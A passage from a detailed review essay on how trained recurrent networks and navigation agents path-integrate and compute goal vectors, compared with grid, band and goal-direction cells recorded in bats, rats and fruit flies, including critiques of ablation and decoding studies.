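An activity map shows that a unit's activity varies with position, but the network may not need that unit to work out where the animal is. In Banino and colleagues' network, for example, the grid-like units only pass on a position that the LSTM has already updated. A simple recurrent network has a single layer of interconnected units, so researchers have to interfere with its units to find out what each one contributes.

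Researchers usually test this by ablation, silencing chosen units in a trained network and measuring how much the position error grows. In these networks a unit affects both the output and the other units at the next step, so silencing it could harm either the readout or the tracking itself. Measuring the error along a path helps to distinguish the two, because damage to the readout adds a roughly constant error from the start, while damage to the tracking lets the error build up. If the error hardly changes, the silenced units may still have contributed something that other units can also supply.

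### Silencing grid-like and band-like units

In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells...*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) used the recurrent network of 4,096 ReLU units designed by Sorscher's group, with the same kind of centre-surround target. They trained it in three environments at once. All three were 2.2 m squares, but the simulated place cells had different centres in each. Each path lasted 20 steps and covered about 40 cm on average.

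After training, 954 units were silent everywhere. Schøyen and colleagues set these aside, along with 11 very active units that had little spatial tuning. They then used an algorithm to sort the other 3,131 units by the rotational symmetry of their maps. Three of the 18 resulting clusters contained band-like units, with stripes in directions about 60 degrees apart. The researchers merged these three clusters by hand into a set of 604 "toroidal cells".

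Toroidal cells are named for the shape of their joint activity. If the animal walks one full repeat of a lattice, in either of two directions, the cells' joint activity returns to its starting state. The possible states therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which Gardner and colleagues had found in recorded grid cells. In the trained network, the band-like units formed a torus in all three environments, but the most grid-like units did not form any simple shape. Only 56 of the toroidal cells were among the 604 units with the highest gridness scores, compared with about 89 expected by chance.

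Schøyen and colleagues then silenced units ten at a time by setting all their incoming connections to zero. They measured the error at the last step and repeated each experiment 30 times. Silencing the most grid-like units raised the error about as much as silencing the same number of random units. Silencing toroidal cells raised it much faster. With 50 toroidal cells silenced, the torus was still recognisable, though one of its holes was less distinct. With 200 silenced, the torus had broken down and the network had lost almost all its ability to track position. Silencing 200 random units left the torus intact.

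Each random removal of 200 units included about 30 of the band-like toroidal cells. The 200 most grid-like units would include about 19 if the overlap were even. These toroidal cells probably caused some of the harm in both comparisons, so the grid-like units may matter even less than the error curves suggest.

In another experiment, the researchers silenced 100 units and measured the error along the path. When the silenced units were grid-like, the error barely changed along the path, as one would expect from a damaged readout. The researchers concluded that the band-like units carry out path integration, while the grid-like units may mainly help turn the result into place-cell activity.

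This is good evidence, but the experiment didn't test tracking over long distances. The grid-like units' pattern repeated about every 84 cm, and a typical path covered only half that distance. Two small clusters of border-like units also had a large effect on the error, so the network needs other cells besides the toroidal ones.

Dorrell and Whittington report that Pettersen and colleagues likewise found that band-like units seemed to do the path integration and that the network could work without its grid-like units. Pettersen also worked on the 2023 study, so this is not a fully independent confirmation. A later model, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, path-integrates with no grid cells. Its designers point out that this doesn't rule out a role for grid cells in path integration, since other spatial cells may be able to do it too.

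### Two rings and one step

In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) grouped a trained network's units by their activity maps, cut the connections between groups to see how information flowed, and analysed each group as an attractor. Based on their results, they questioned whether grid cells are the main integrator of velocity and proposed a hierarchy of band and grid cells instead.

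As Dorrell and Whittington describe the account, the network splits two-dimensional path integration into two one-dimensional problems and solves each with a ring attractor. Theorists first proposed this circuit for head direction, and experiments have since confirmed it in the fruit fly. One group of neurons forms a ring with a single bump of activity, whose position encodes an angle. Two more groups push the bump around the ring, one in each direction.

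In the trained network, each ring encodes how far the animal has moved along one direction, resetting to zero after a fixed distance. A unit on the ring responds to one part of this cycle, regardless of the animal's position perpendicular to that direction, so its activity map consists of parallel stripes.

Suppose the stripes repeat every 60 cm. One ring measures distance east, and the other measures distance along a line 60 degrees north of east. The animal moves 10 cm east.

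1. The velocity signal pushes the bump on the eastward ring a sixth of the way round, or 60 degrees.
2. The same movement covers only 5 cm along the other line (10 × cos 60°), so the bump on the second ring moves 30 degrees.
3. Each grid-like unit adds up input from band-like units whose stripes cross at its firing fields. The active stripes now cross at the animal's new position, so the grid-like units with fields there become active.

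Two sets of equally spaced stripes that cross at 60 degrees meet at the points of a triangular lattice. The grid-like units share an orientation because they all combine the same stripes. The network builds these stripes because the centre-surround target rewards striped activity. A third set of stripes, like the one Schøyen's group found, can make the firing fields rounder. It adds no information about position, since its angle is always the second ring's angle minus the first's.

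This would explain the ablation results. The grid-like units receive the updated position from the rings, so the rings still work when the grid-like units are silenced, but silencing the band-like units leaves nothing to update.

### The same step in a continuous attractor network

In a continuous attractor network, the grid cells themselves store the position, so silencing them would destroy the memory of it. In Dorrell and Whittington's version, each pure grid cell excites several conjunctive cells that have the same firing fields but prefer different headings. When the animal moves 10 cm east, the velocity signal strengthens the east-preferring conjunctive cells, which project back to pure grid cells whose fields lie slightly further east. The cells ahead of each bump become more active and those behind it fall quiet, so the pattern shifts by about 14% of the distance between bumps (the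 same 60 cm stripes give a lattice spacing of 69 cm). Burak and Fiete used the same neurons to store the position and shift the pattern, but the shifted connections work in the same way.

Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2023 that their trained networks generalise this mechanism. They first looked for activity patterns that barely change when the animal stands still, and found many. These patterns formed a torus in a six-dimensional part of the activity space that contained 52% of the variance. When the animal crossed the arena, the activity wrapped around the torus several times.

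The units of a trained network come in no particular order, unlike the neurons of a hand-wired model, which are laid out on a sheet. So the researchers measured where each unit's map peaked along three directions 60 degrees apart, and used these measurements to place units with similar maps next to each other on a 64 by 64 sheet. Stable activity then appeared as a hexagonal arrangement of bumps. Sorting hexagonal maps by their shifts produces such an arrangement almost automatically, which makes the result less surprising.

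The connections are a better test because the sorting didn't use them. Individual units' outgoing connections had no visible pattern, but when averaged over all units, they were excitatory at short distances and inhibitory further away, as in a hand-wired model.

To see how the network moves the bumps, Sorscher and colleagues worked out the effect of a small velocity v on a stable pattern. The extra input to unit i is

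Δᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ σ′ⱼ (Mⱼ · v)

Here Mⱼ holds unit j's two velocity weights, Jᵢⱼ is the connection from unit j to unit i, and σ′ⱼ is the slope of unit j's activation function. The velocity first changes the activity of each unit j, and that change reaches unit i through the recurrent connections one time step later. With ReLUs, the slope is 1 for active units and 0 for silent ones, so only active units pass the change on. Which units are active depends on where the animal is, so the same velocity affects different units at different positions.

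A hand-wired network usually has four groups of neurons whose connections are shifted north, south, east or west. The trained network had no such groups, and the average shift of its units' connections was close to zero. But when the researchers summed the effect over all the units, they found that movement excited the leading edge of each bump of activity and inhibited the trailing edge, an attractor mechanism that was not visible in single units.

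### Which units does the network need?

Sorscher and colleagues also ran an ablation, and their result seems to contradict that of Schøyen's group. Silencing the units with the highest gridness scores made tracking significantly worse, while silencing those with the lowest scores did not. They concluded that the grid-like units form the core of the path integrator and that irregular units help with the readout, whereas Schøyen's group had attributed the readout to the grid-like units.

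The measurements conflict less than the conclusions. Sorscher's group compared the effects of removing units from the top and bottom of the gridness ranking, and band-like units may well fall in the middle. The bottom could also include silent units, which made up nearly a quarter of Schøyen's network, and removing those would change nothing. The 2023 ablation therefore shows that grid-like units matter more than the lowest-scoring ones, but it doesn't compare them with band-like units.

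To support their view of the readout, Sorscher and colleagues reconstructed place-cell maps from growing sets of units. Adding irregular units kept improving the fit, whereas adding idealised grid cells soon stopped helping. But the idealised cells were shifted copies of one three-wave pattern. All such copies are combinations of the same six waves (a sine and a cosine for each direction) and a constant, so cells beyond about the seventh could add little. The comparison shows that varied maps help the readout, but it can't rule out other roles for the irregular units.

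The two readings can both be right as descriptions of the whole population. Combining two circles gives a torus, so two rings have the same set of states as one sheet with joined edges. Sorscher's group found their torus by projecting the activity onto three pairs of axes, one pair for each wave direction. Evenly shifted stripes in those directions would give the same result even if no unit were grid-like. A torus with two ring-like coordinates can also come from grid cells rather than band-like cells. In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, researchers decoded two circular coordinates from grid cells recorded in a mouse, and each coordinate formed stripes across the arena.

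The two readings can't both be right about which units store and update the position. The band-like account has better support, because Schøyen's group silenced band-like units as a separate category and Chu's group reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The results still conflict on whether high-scoring units form a torus. In the network from Sorscher's group, the activity of these units returned closely to its earlier states as the animal moved, as it should on a torus, but in Schøyen's network they formed no clear torus. Training in three environments may have caused the difference.

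Ablating one ring at a time would be a more direct test. If the rings are separate, silencing one should mainly impair tracking along its own direction, unless a third set of stripes can take over. If the units instead form a single two-dimensional sheet, damaging it should impair tracking in every direction.

### The missing conjunctive cells

Recordings from the brain support the attractor model's use of conjunctive cells. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left-right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal-hippocampal maps of space*, found that in freely moving rats, the position encoded by grid and place cells sweeps outwards from the animal during each cycle of the theta rhythm, which repeats several times a second. The sweeps go left in one cycle and right in the next. A directional signal in the parasubiculum, a nearby region, alternates with them and probably reaches the grid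 cells through conjunctive cells.

Vollan and colleagues also inferred connections between cells from the timing of their spikes. Dorrell and Whittington report that these connections match the shifted projections of the attractor model, which they consider very strong support for the model. This is probably the best evidence available, but it is indirect, because two cells can also fire in close succession when they share an input. The sweeps also reach places the animal has never visited, so the shifted connections may serve to scan the surroundings as well as to track the animal's movement.

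According to Dorrell and Whittington, no one has reported a trained network that path-integrates with conjunctive grid cells. The heading-tuned grid-like units of Banino and colleagues are not an exception, because they come after the LSTM and so could not have updated its position estimate. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that standard trained networks and brains seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms, for reasons still unknown.

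"Fundamentally" may be too strong, because a ring attractor also moves its bump through shifted connections, although it shifts stripes instead of a lattice. The form of the velocity input might partly explain the difference. These networks receive velocity as two signed numbers, and a weighted sum gives the speed along any ring's direction, so a network can drive each ring without building cells that prefer particular headings. The brain, by contrast, already has head-direction cells. Sorscher and colleagues suggest extending their model by adding head-direction signals to the input, which could show whether conjunctive cells then appear.

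## How does an agent with a grid layer find its way to a goal?

Path integration combines a known position with a movement to give a new position. Returning to a remembered goal is the inverse problem, in which the animal knows two positions and needs the movement that connects them. In vector-based navigation, it computes the goal's distance and direction and heads straight there, even over ground it has never crossed. Theorists had proposed that grid cells make this calculation possible, and Banino and colleagues built an agent to test the proposal. The agent navigates well and clearly uses its stored record of the goal, but it is harder to establish that it does so by comparing grid codes as the theory describes.

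### From two grid codes to a vector

The modules of 9, 10 and 11 positions described earlier represent a position on a line by its remainders after division by those numbers. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, pointed out that such a grid code is a residue number system, which computer engineers use for fast arithmetic because it needs no carrying between digits. Each module can therefore subtract one remainder from another without information from the other modules.

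To return to a goal, the agent needs a stored copy of the grid code from its last visit there. Subtracting the current code from the stored one, module by module, gives the code for the displacement from the agent to the goal. With the same three modules, suppose the agent is at 137 and the goal is at 412.

| | Module of 9 | Module of 10 | Module of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (412) | 7 | 2 | 5 |
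| Agent (137) | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Difference | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the module of 10, 2 − 7 is −5, which is the same as 5 on a cycle of ten. The 0 in the last column means the displacement is a multiple of 11. The 5 in the middle column narrows the possibilities to 55, 165, 275 and so on, in steps of 110. Of those below 990, only 275 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 9, and it matches the actual displacement, 412 − 137.

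The whole code repeats every 990 positions, so the same differences also fit a move of 715 to the left, but that move would take the agent off the end of this line. An agent that knew the differences but not its own position could be sure of the answer only on a line of up to 495 positions. Fiete and colleagues point out that the code's sensitivity to small errors has one benefit, because an animal that never travels very far can recognise a distant answer as impossible.

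Real lattice spacings are not whole numbers. Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, give a version that works for any spacing. If module i has spacing sᵢ, and its phases at the two positions differ by Δpᵢ radians, then the displacement d satisfies

Δpᵢ + 2πnᵢ = 2πd / sᵢ

for every module. Here nᵢ is the number of whole cycles between the two positions, which the module itself does not record. The task is to find whole numbers nᵢ for which all the modules agree on d. If one plots the left side against 1/sᵢ, the right choice puts all the points on a straight line through the origin, and the slope of the line gives the distance. On a flat floor, the same calculation along two axes of the lattice gives both distance and direction.

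This calculation would be difficult for a circuit of neurons. According to Fiete and colleagues, a simple weighted sum of grid-cell activity cannot give distance over long ranges, because distant positions can have similar codes, so an animal would need a dedicated circuit to extract it. Over short distances, similar codes mean nearby positions, so rats that find their way home across an enclosure about 2 m wide may not need such a circuit.

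Bush and colleagues simulated four circuits that could extract the vector to the goal. In one, separate groups of cells decode the present position and the goal, and other cells compare the two. Two more use "vector cells", each of which responds to a particular displacement. In one of these circuits, the vector cells detect the matching phase differences from which grid cells are active together, and in the other they use the timing of the grid cells' spikes. The fourth runs the path integrator while the animal stays still, shifting the grid code along an axis until it matches the goal's code. The length of the search gives the distance.

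None of these circuits strictly requires hexagonal firing patterns. Bush and colleagues note that band cells, which fire in stripes, could supply the same phases. The calculation gives a direction relative to the world, so another circuit has to turn it into a movement relative to the animal's body.

### The parts of the agent

Banino and colleagues' agent receives a small colour image of its virtual surroundings and chooses among six actions, such as rotating slightly or accelerating forwards. It has three main parts, and the program also stores a record of the goal for it.

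The vision module is a convolutional network, the standard design for processing images. It uses the image to estimate how active a set of simulated place cells and head-direction cells should be, which gives an estimate of the agent's position and heading. The program passes this estimate on only about 5% of the time, to imitate an animal that occasionally sees a landmark.

The grid network is a version of the path integrator described earlier, an LSTM followed by a linear layer, which here has 256 units. It receives noisy velocity signals and occasional estimates from the vision module. Unlike the earlier network, it does not start from a known position, so it has to use vision to locate itself at the start and whenever the program moves the agent. After 15 seconds of movement, its average error in a 2.5 m square arena was 12 cm. The doubt about whether grid-like units differ from filtered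 noise applies here too.

The policy LSTM, with 256 units, controls the agent. Its inputs are features from a second convolutional network, the last reward, the previous action and the linear layer's activity from two different times. The current grid code is the layer's activity now. The goal grid code is its activity when the agent last reached the goal, which the program records and then supplies at every step. Until the agent first finds the goal in an episode, this input is all zeros. The policy LSTM outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

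Only the policy and its image network learn from reward. They are trained with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor–critic), which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network had estimated. The vision module and the grid network use supervised learning on the agent's stored experience to predict the place-cell and head-direction activity for its true position and heading. No gradients pass between the three parts, so the reward for reaching goals did not create the grid-like units and could influence them only by changing which paths the agent took.

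The designers also decided that the agent would remember the goal and chose the form of that memory. They gave the policy the two codes that, according to the theory, an animal must compare. The policy still had to learn how to turn those codes into an action.

### Four tests in an open arena

Banino and colleagues ran their main tests in the square arena. Each episode lasted 90 seconds, and the unmarked goal changed position between episodes. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and the program moved it to a random location. The grid agent averaged 289 points, or about 29 arrivals. After finding the goal once, it usually went straight back there.

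After the agent's sixth arrival, the researchers replaced the goal code with the grid code from a random point the agent had visited. The agent went directly to that point and circled it, although nothing was there. This is the most direct evidence in the paper, because changing one input changed the agent's destination. It shows that the goal code determines where the agent goes, but not how the policy turns the code into a direction. An agent with a stored place-cell code might well behave the same way.

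An agent trained without the goal code scored 123, close to the 112 scored by a baseline A3C agent with neither grid nor place codes. Evidently, knowing its own position helped the agent little without a record of the goal's position. But this would be true whatever format the record was in.

The place-cell agent is a more informative comparison. Instead of grid codes, its policy received the true activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells at its present position and at the goal. It scored 238, according to Banino and colleagues. On these figures, an agent that stored the goal as a place code gained about 70% of the grid agent's advantage over the baseline. The researchers chose the best of three field widths for this agent and also built two versions with mixed field sizes, matched to the firing fields of the grid-like units, which scored 212 and 225. The grid layer did better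 than every place code they tried, but most of the gain came from having a stored goal position at all.

Another control agent received the grid network's predictions of place-cell and head-direction activity instead of the linear layer's activity. It did much worse than the grid agent in the mazes. The network computes those predictions directly from the linear layer, so the difference probably lies in the format of the code rather than the amount of information it contains. But hexagonal maps are only one of several ways the linear layer's format differs from a place code. A better control would use a linear layer that tracks position without grid-like maps. Banino and colleagues might have been able to make one by training without dropout, since the regular patterns disappeared without it in the earlier network.

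The researchers also tested whether they could decode the distance and direction to the goal from the policy LSTM's activity. They used a short period soon after the program had moved the agent, after it had time to locate itself but before it could learn a route. The correlation between decoded and true values was higher in the agent with a grid layer than in the place-cell agent, by 0.17 for distance and 0.22 for direction. In a maze with several rooms, the differences were 0.44 for distance and 0.52 for direction.

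The decoder was a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, fitted to the whole population. Banino and colleagues report no analysis of individual units in the policy LSTM, so their results do not show whether any single unit is tuned to the goal's distance or direction.

We would also expect a distance signal in any agent of this kind that has learned the goal's location, because the policy LSTM has to estimate future reward, and reward comes sooner when the goal is closer. Similarly, once the agent has turned towards the goal, its heading reveals the goal's direction, so a better navigator will tend to give better direction decoding however it navigates. The maze result is somewhat stronger evidence for straight-line distance, because walls make the route longer than the straight line, but the two lengths are still likely to be correlated.

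The supplement also reports that decoding errors predicted how accurately the agent then reached the goal. It gives the correlation as 0.22 for both distance and direction, but the confidence intervals beside it are entirely negative. A minus sign is probably missing, but the result cannot be used as evidence as printed.

The agent could also find the vector without comparing phases. The grid network's final step is a softmax, which exponentiates each output and divides it by the total. To reproduce the Gaussian place-cell targets exactly, the outputs zᵢ and zⱼ before this step must differ by

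zᵢ − zⱼ = x · (μᵢ − μⱼ) / σ² + constant

where x is the agent's position, μᵢ and μⱼ are the centres of the two place cells, and σ is their width. The squared terms in x cancel, which leaves a quantity that rises steadily in one direction across the floor. Each output is a weighted sum of the linear layer's activity. A layer that matched the targets perfectly would therefore contain the agent's ordinary coordinates, whatever its individual maps looked like, and the policy could simply subtract one pair of coordinates from the other. The trained network matches its targets only approximately, so this is a possibility and not a finding. A regression of the agent's position on the linear layer's activity would show how much of this information is there.

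In the last test, the researchers trained agents with a random 20% of the goal code silenced, changing the selection every 100 training steps so that the agents would learn to tolerate damage. They then silenced a quarter of the goal code in the best agent. It scored 126.1 when they silenced the most grid-like units and 152.5 when they silenced random units. As a stricter control, they silenced units that had several firing fields but were not grid-like, and the agent scored 151.7. Distance decoding was also slightly worse without the grid-like units, with a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.45 after random silencing.

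In *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents*, a post for DeepMind, the AI company that developed the agent, Banino, Kumaran and colleagues (2018) call the grid-like units "critical" for vector-based navigation. Episode scores in the two conditions differed by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. Banino and colleagues call this effect relatively mild and suggest that the agent had learned to cope with an incomplete code.

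The published 95% interval for this effect, 0.34 to 0.42, appears too narrow. The formula in the supplement adds two terms, but the printed intervals match the second term alone. With both terms and 100 episodes per condition, the interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.66. The effect is still distinguishable from zero, but its size is very uncertain. The wider interval covers only the variation between episodes for a single trained agent, and another agent might respond differently.

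The result is hard to interpret mainly because the supplement gives no score for this agent with its goal code intact. Both scores are far below the standard agent's 289, but either the silencing or the altered training could be the cause. The score of 126.1 is also very close to the 123 of the agent with no goal code. If those two agents are comparable, silencing the most grid-like quarter of the units removed almost all the benefit of the goal code, and the small effect size understates how much those units matter. Otherwise, the result shows only a modest difference between two kinds of damage.

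The rest of the goal code includes border-like, head-direction and irregular units. The researchers excluded units strongly tuned to heading from the random selection, but apparently not from the grid-like selection. This probably matters little, because the policy receives the agent's present heading through the current grid code, which they left intact. More seriously, they matched the control units for number of firing fields, but not for how active they were or how much information they carried about position. Grid-like units might matter more for either of these reasons, even if their hexagonal pattern contributes nothing.

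### Mazes and shortcuts

Banino and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with several rooms. In the "goal-driven" maze, the layout and the goal's position changed with each episode. The "goal-doors" maze also had doors that opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal. The table gives the reported average scores.

| Environment | Grid agent | Place-cell agent | Baseline (A3C) | Human expert |
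|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-driven maze | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
| Goal-doors maze | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Larger goal-doors maze | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | not tested |
| Shortcut maze with five corridors | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 | not tested |

The grid agent's advantage over the place-cell agent was largest in the goal-doors maze, where a route that had worked a moment earlier could be closed. This fits well with the theory that grid cells support vector navigation, because an agent that can compute the goal's direction can look for another way round when its route closes, instead of starting again like an agent that has only learned the route.

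The comparison with the human expert is less informative. The expert, a professional game player, practised for 10 episodes, while the agent trained for a billion steps, or about 185,000 episodes. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to draw direct conclusions from this comparison. The comparison with the baseline agent is also uneven, because that agent never received the supervised training that taught the grid network to track position. Two agents with external memory, which also did poorly, lacked this training too.

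The researchers trained 60 copies of each agent with different settings and random seeds, but plotted learning curves for only the best 30. They applied the same selection to every agent, so it doesn't obviously favour the grid agent. When they compared all 60 copies of each, they found that the grid agent was the least sensitive to settings and seeds.

Selection may be more of a problem in the larger maze, which measured 2.7 by 4.25 m instead of 2.7 by 2.7 m, because the researchers tested only the best copy of each agent there, without further training. Episodes lasted 210 seconds instead of 90. After adjusting for episode length, the grid agent collected reward at a little over half its earlier rate, while the baseline agent collected it about twice as fast as before. The baseline's improvement is strange in a larger maze, and perhaps its best copy was much better than its typical one.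 The grid agent still scored far higher than the others, and its estimate of future reward roughly followed the straight-line distance to the goal, even outside the area where it had trained.

None of these environments tests the long-range decoding that interested the theorists. If the agent's grid-like units had spacings like those of the earlier network, the widest patterns would repeat only two or three times across the arena and about four times along the larger maze. The policy never had to distinguish among dozens of repeats, the case where a dedicated circuit for comparing grid codes would be most needed.

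The last experiments tested whether the agent would take a shortcut. One maze, modelled on a classic experiment with rats, had five parallel corridors between the start and the goal. At first, only the corridor at one end was open. After the agent reached the goal, all five doors opened, and the grid agent then preferred the corridors that led most directly to the goal. The comparison agents did not do so reliably. All the agents had already navigated the goal-doors maze, so they had a lot of experience with doors that opened and closed.

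The second maze controlled for this better. During training, the corridors on the shortest routes were closed at both ends, so the agents could not enter them or see inside. The grid and place-cell agents performed about equally well at this stage. When the researchers opened the corridors, the grid agent used them, but the place-cell agent kept to the longer route it had learned. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells*, Banino said the work gave "a proof of principle that grid cells are used for taking shortcuts".

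The shortcuts are good evidence that the agent has some estimate of the straight-line direction to the goal, because a memorised route would not lead it into a corridor it had never entered. They are weaker evidence that the agent uses grid cells to find that direction, because the policy receives the whole linear layer, and coordinates extracted from that layer would lead the agent to the same corridor as a comparison of grid phases.

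Francesco Savelli and James Knierim, neuroscientists at Johns Hopkins University, reached a similar judgement in a commentary on the paper, which Portside republished as *AI Mimics Brain Codes for Navigation*. They found the improved navigation compelling as a proof of concept, but noted that the researchers had inferred the vector calculation indirectly, from correlational analyses. This is a little harsh on the false-goal and silencing tests, which were interventions, although both changed the input to the supposed calculation rather than the calculation itself. Savelli also told Science News, in *This AI uses the same kind of brain wiring as mammals*, that it was still unclear how the agent used its grid-like units.

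The agent's wiring makes one of the circuits proposed by Bush and colleagues unlikely. That circuit searches for the goal by shifting the grid code with imagined movements, but the policy cannot send imagined movements to the grid network. The policy could run this search only if it had learned to simulate that network internally. The published tests don't distinguish the other proposed circuits from one another or from subtracting coordinates.

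Researchers who want to settle this have to rebuild the agent first. Banino and colleagues did not release the agent's code, because it relied on proprietary components. They made the two main mazes public and promised the code for the supervised experiments, and they say their description is detailed enough for others to replicate the work independently.

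## Do goal-vector signals arise in other agents, and do they match those of animals?

Banino and colleagues decoded the distance and direction to a goal from their agent's controlling network, but they had given the agent a separately trained grid layer and a stored record of the goal. It is less clear whether an agent trained by reward alone would develop such a signal, or whether the signal would resemble those found in bats, rats and flies.

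The comparison depends partly on the reference frame. An allocentric signal is fixed to the world, so it represents a goal as north-east, for example, whichever way the animal faces. An egocentric signal is relative to the body, so the goal's direction changes from 40 degrees left to straight ahead when the animal turns towards it. Subtracting the animal's heading from the allocentric direction gives the egocentric one.

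### Goal cells in the bat

Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues (2017), in *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats*, trained three fruit bats to fly around a room measuring 5.8 by 4.6 m and land on a single perch, where they found banana. The bats took winding routes, averaging about 16 m per flight, so they approached and passed the perch at every angle. At each moment the researchers calculated

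γ = α − φ

where α is the direction from the bat to the goal and φ is the direction of flight. Both angles are allocentric, and the difference between them is egocentric. Sarel and colleagues used the direction of flight because their cameras were too far away to measure which way the head pointed.

Of 309 neurons recorded in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, 58 (19%) were tuned to γ, the direction of the goal relative to the animal's heading. Some fired most when the goal was to one side or behind, but an unusually large number fired most when it was straight ahead.

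An ordinary place cell could look like a goal-direction cell if the bat usually crossed its firing field at the same angle to the goal. Sarel and colleagues therefore kept only cells whose goal tuning was stronger than place tuning and the bat's flight paths could explain. Of the 58 cells, 26 had no significant place tuning, and 18 were tuned to neither place nor head direction.

The researchers also hid the goal behind a curtain that blocked sight, smell and echolocation. In the periods when the bat could not see the goal, 43 of 158 cells were tuned to its direction, so the signal must draw on memory. When the researchers moved the goal to the middle of the room, 27 of the 43 lost their tuning to the old location. The other 16 kept it, and in a few cells the tuning faded over 10 to 15 minutes, perhaps as a trace of the earlier goal.

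Of the 309 neurons, 16% responded to distance, including some of the goal-direction cells. Most of these distance cells tracked the remaining length of the flight more closely than the straight-line distance, although a smaller group encoded the straight-line distance. Many fired most in the last 2 m, where distance is hard to separate from the expectation of reward. But almost half fired most at distances greater than 2 m, some as far as 10 m, which makes reward a less likely explanation for them.

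### Two kinds of signal in the same rats

An animal tends to move towards its goal whenever it can, so researchers have few chances to record its neurons while it faces another way. *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* (Ormond and O'Keefe, 2022) avoids this problem by using a "honeycomb maze" of 61 hexagonal platforms that rise and sink separately. A rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring platforms rise, steps onto one of them, and repeats this until it reaches an unmarked goal. While it waits, it looks in all directions.

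The researchers recorded 456 place cells from five rats. For each cell, they tested 986 points on and around the maze and measured how strongly the cell's firing depended on the direction of each point relative to the rat's head. They called the point with the strongest dependence the cell's convergence sink. With so many points tested, even an untuned cell will appear tuned to one of them by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search on 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, and counted a cell as tuned only if its dependence on its best point was stronger than that found in 95% of the shuffled searches. Of the 456 cells, 142 (31%) passed this and a further shuffling test.

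The sinks were scattered widely, but in four of the five rats they were densest around the goal. On average, the cells fired most when their sinks were nearly straight ahead. The combined firing was therefore strongest when the rat faced the goal and weakened as it turned away. A rat offered two platforms could choose correctly by taking the one in the direction of stronger firing.

When Ormond and O'Keefe moved the goal, the sinks regrouped around the new location, mainly because some cells lost their sinks and others gained them. When the rats foraged for scattered food, only 13% of place cells had sinks, and the sinks did not cluster around the maze's usual goal.

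These cells have egocentric tuning, though each sink is a fixed place in the room. Recordings from the same five rats also contain an allocentric signal. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) decoded 137,651 theta sweeps from the honeycomb maze recordings. Theta sweeps are outward movements of encoded position, which Vollan and colleagues had seen alternate between left and right. In the maze, the sweeps tended to run towards the remembered goal, even when the rat was moving away from it.

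This signal depends on the order in which many place cells fire, so testing one cell at a time could miss it. It does not seem to come simply from the cells with egocentric goal tuning, which fired no more during goalward sweeps than during other sweeps.

### From a direction in the world to a turn in the fly

In fruit flies, researchers have traced much of the path from a goal signal to a movement. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, studied the central complex, a region in the middle of the fly's brain where one group of neurons encodes the fly's heading and another encodes the direction it is trying to travel, both in allocentric coordinates. A third group compares the two and produces an egocentric steering signal. Because the goal is a direction, the circuit does not need to represent a place or a distance.

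Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, examined the three populations of cells that connect the heading system to the fly's movement system. Each receives its own copy of the heading signal, and the copies are shifted by about 120 degrees relative to one another. A simplified calculation shows why the shifts are useful. Let δ be the angle by which the goal lies to the right of the fly's heading, and suppose that each population's activity follows a cosine:

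right-turning cells: cos(δ − 60°)

left-turning cells: cos(δ + 60°)

right minus left: √3 sin δ

If the goal is 30 degrees to the right, the right-turning cells are at 0.87 and the left-turning cells at 0, so the fly turns right. If the fly faces the goal, both groups are equally active and it keeps going. They are also equally active when it faces directly away from the goal, which would leave it stuck on the wrong course. The third population, with a shift of 180 degrees, is most active there and can strengthen the turn. Real neurons do not follow exact cosines, but the example shows how a circuit can subtract one angle from another by comparing shifted copies.

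The right- and left-turning cells also connect directly to DNa02, a neuron involved in steering, according to the wiring analysis in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*.

### Agents that already know where the goal is

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross unfamiliar virtual houses without vision. Each agent was a three-layer LSTM network with no grid layer. It learned from rewards for getting closer to the goal and for stopping within 20 cm of it. The agents reached the goal in 95% of episodes, although their paths were much longer than the shortest route.

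At every step, the agent received the goal's coordinates, its own coordinates and its heading, all relative to where it had started. It also received its distance to the goal once it came within half a metre. It could therefore get an allocentric goal vector by subtracting its own coordinates from the goal's. If the agent is at (2, 1) and the goal is at (5, 5), the vector is (3, 4), which is 5 m long and points 53 degrees anticlockwise from the first axis. Finding such a vector in the network would not show that the agent had developed a sense of where the goal was.

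Like the fly's circuit, the agent does have to relate the goal's direction to its own heading, because it can only go forward, stop, or turn left or right by 10 degrees. If its heading in the example is 20 degrees, the goal is 33 degrees to the left, and in open space the agent should turn left three times. The agent must have learned to compute an egocentric signal of this kind, if it has one, but Wijmans and colleagues looked mainly for information about walls and past positions.

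A decoder could reconstruct rough floor plans from the agent's final memory. The researchers also copied that memory into a second agent trained to use such memories, and sent it on the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85% for path efficiency, about 13 points more than when it started with an empty memory. The transplant shows that the memory affected the route and held useful information about the building, but not how the agents represented the goal, because both received the goal's coordinates.

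### Agents that have to find the goal

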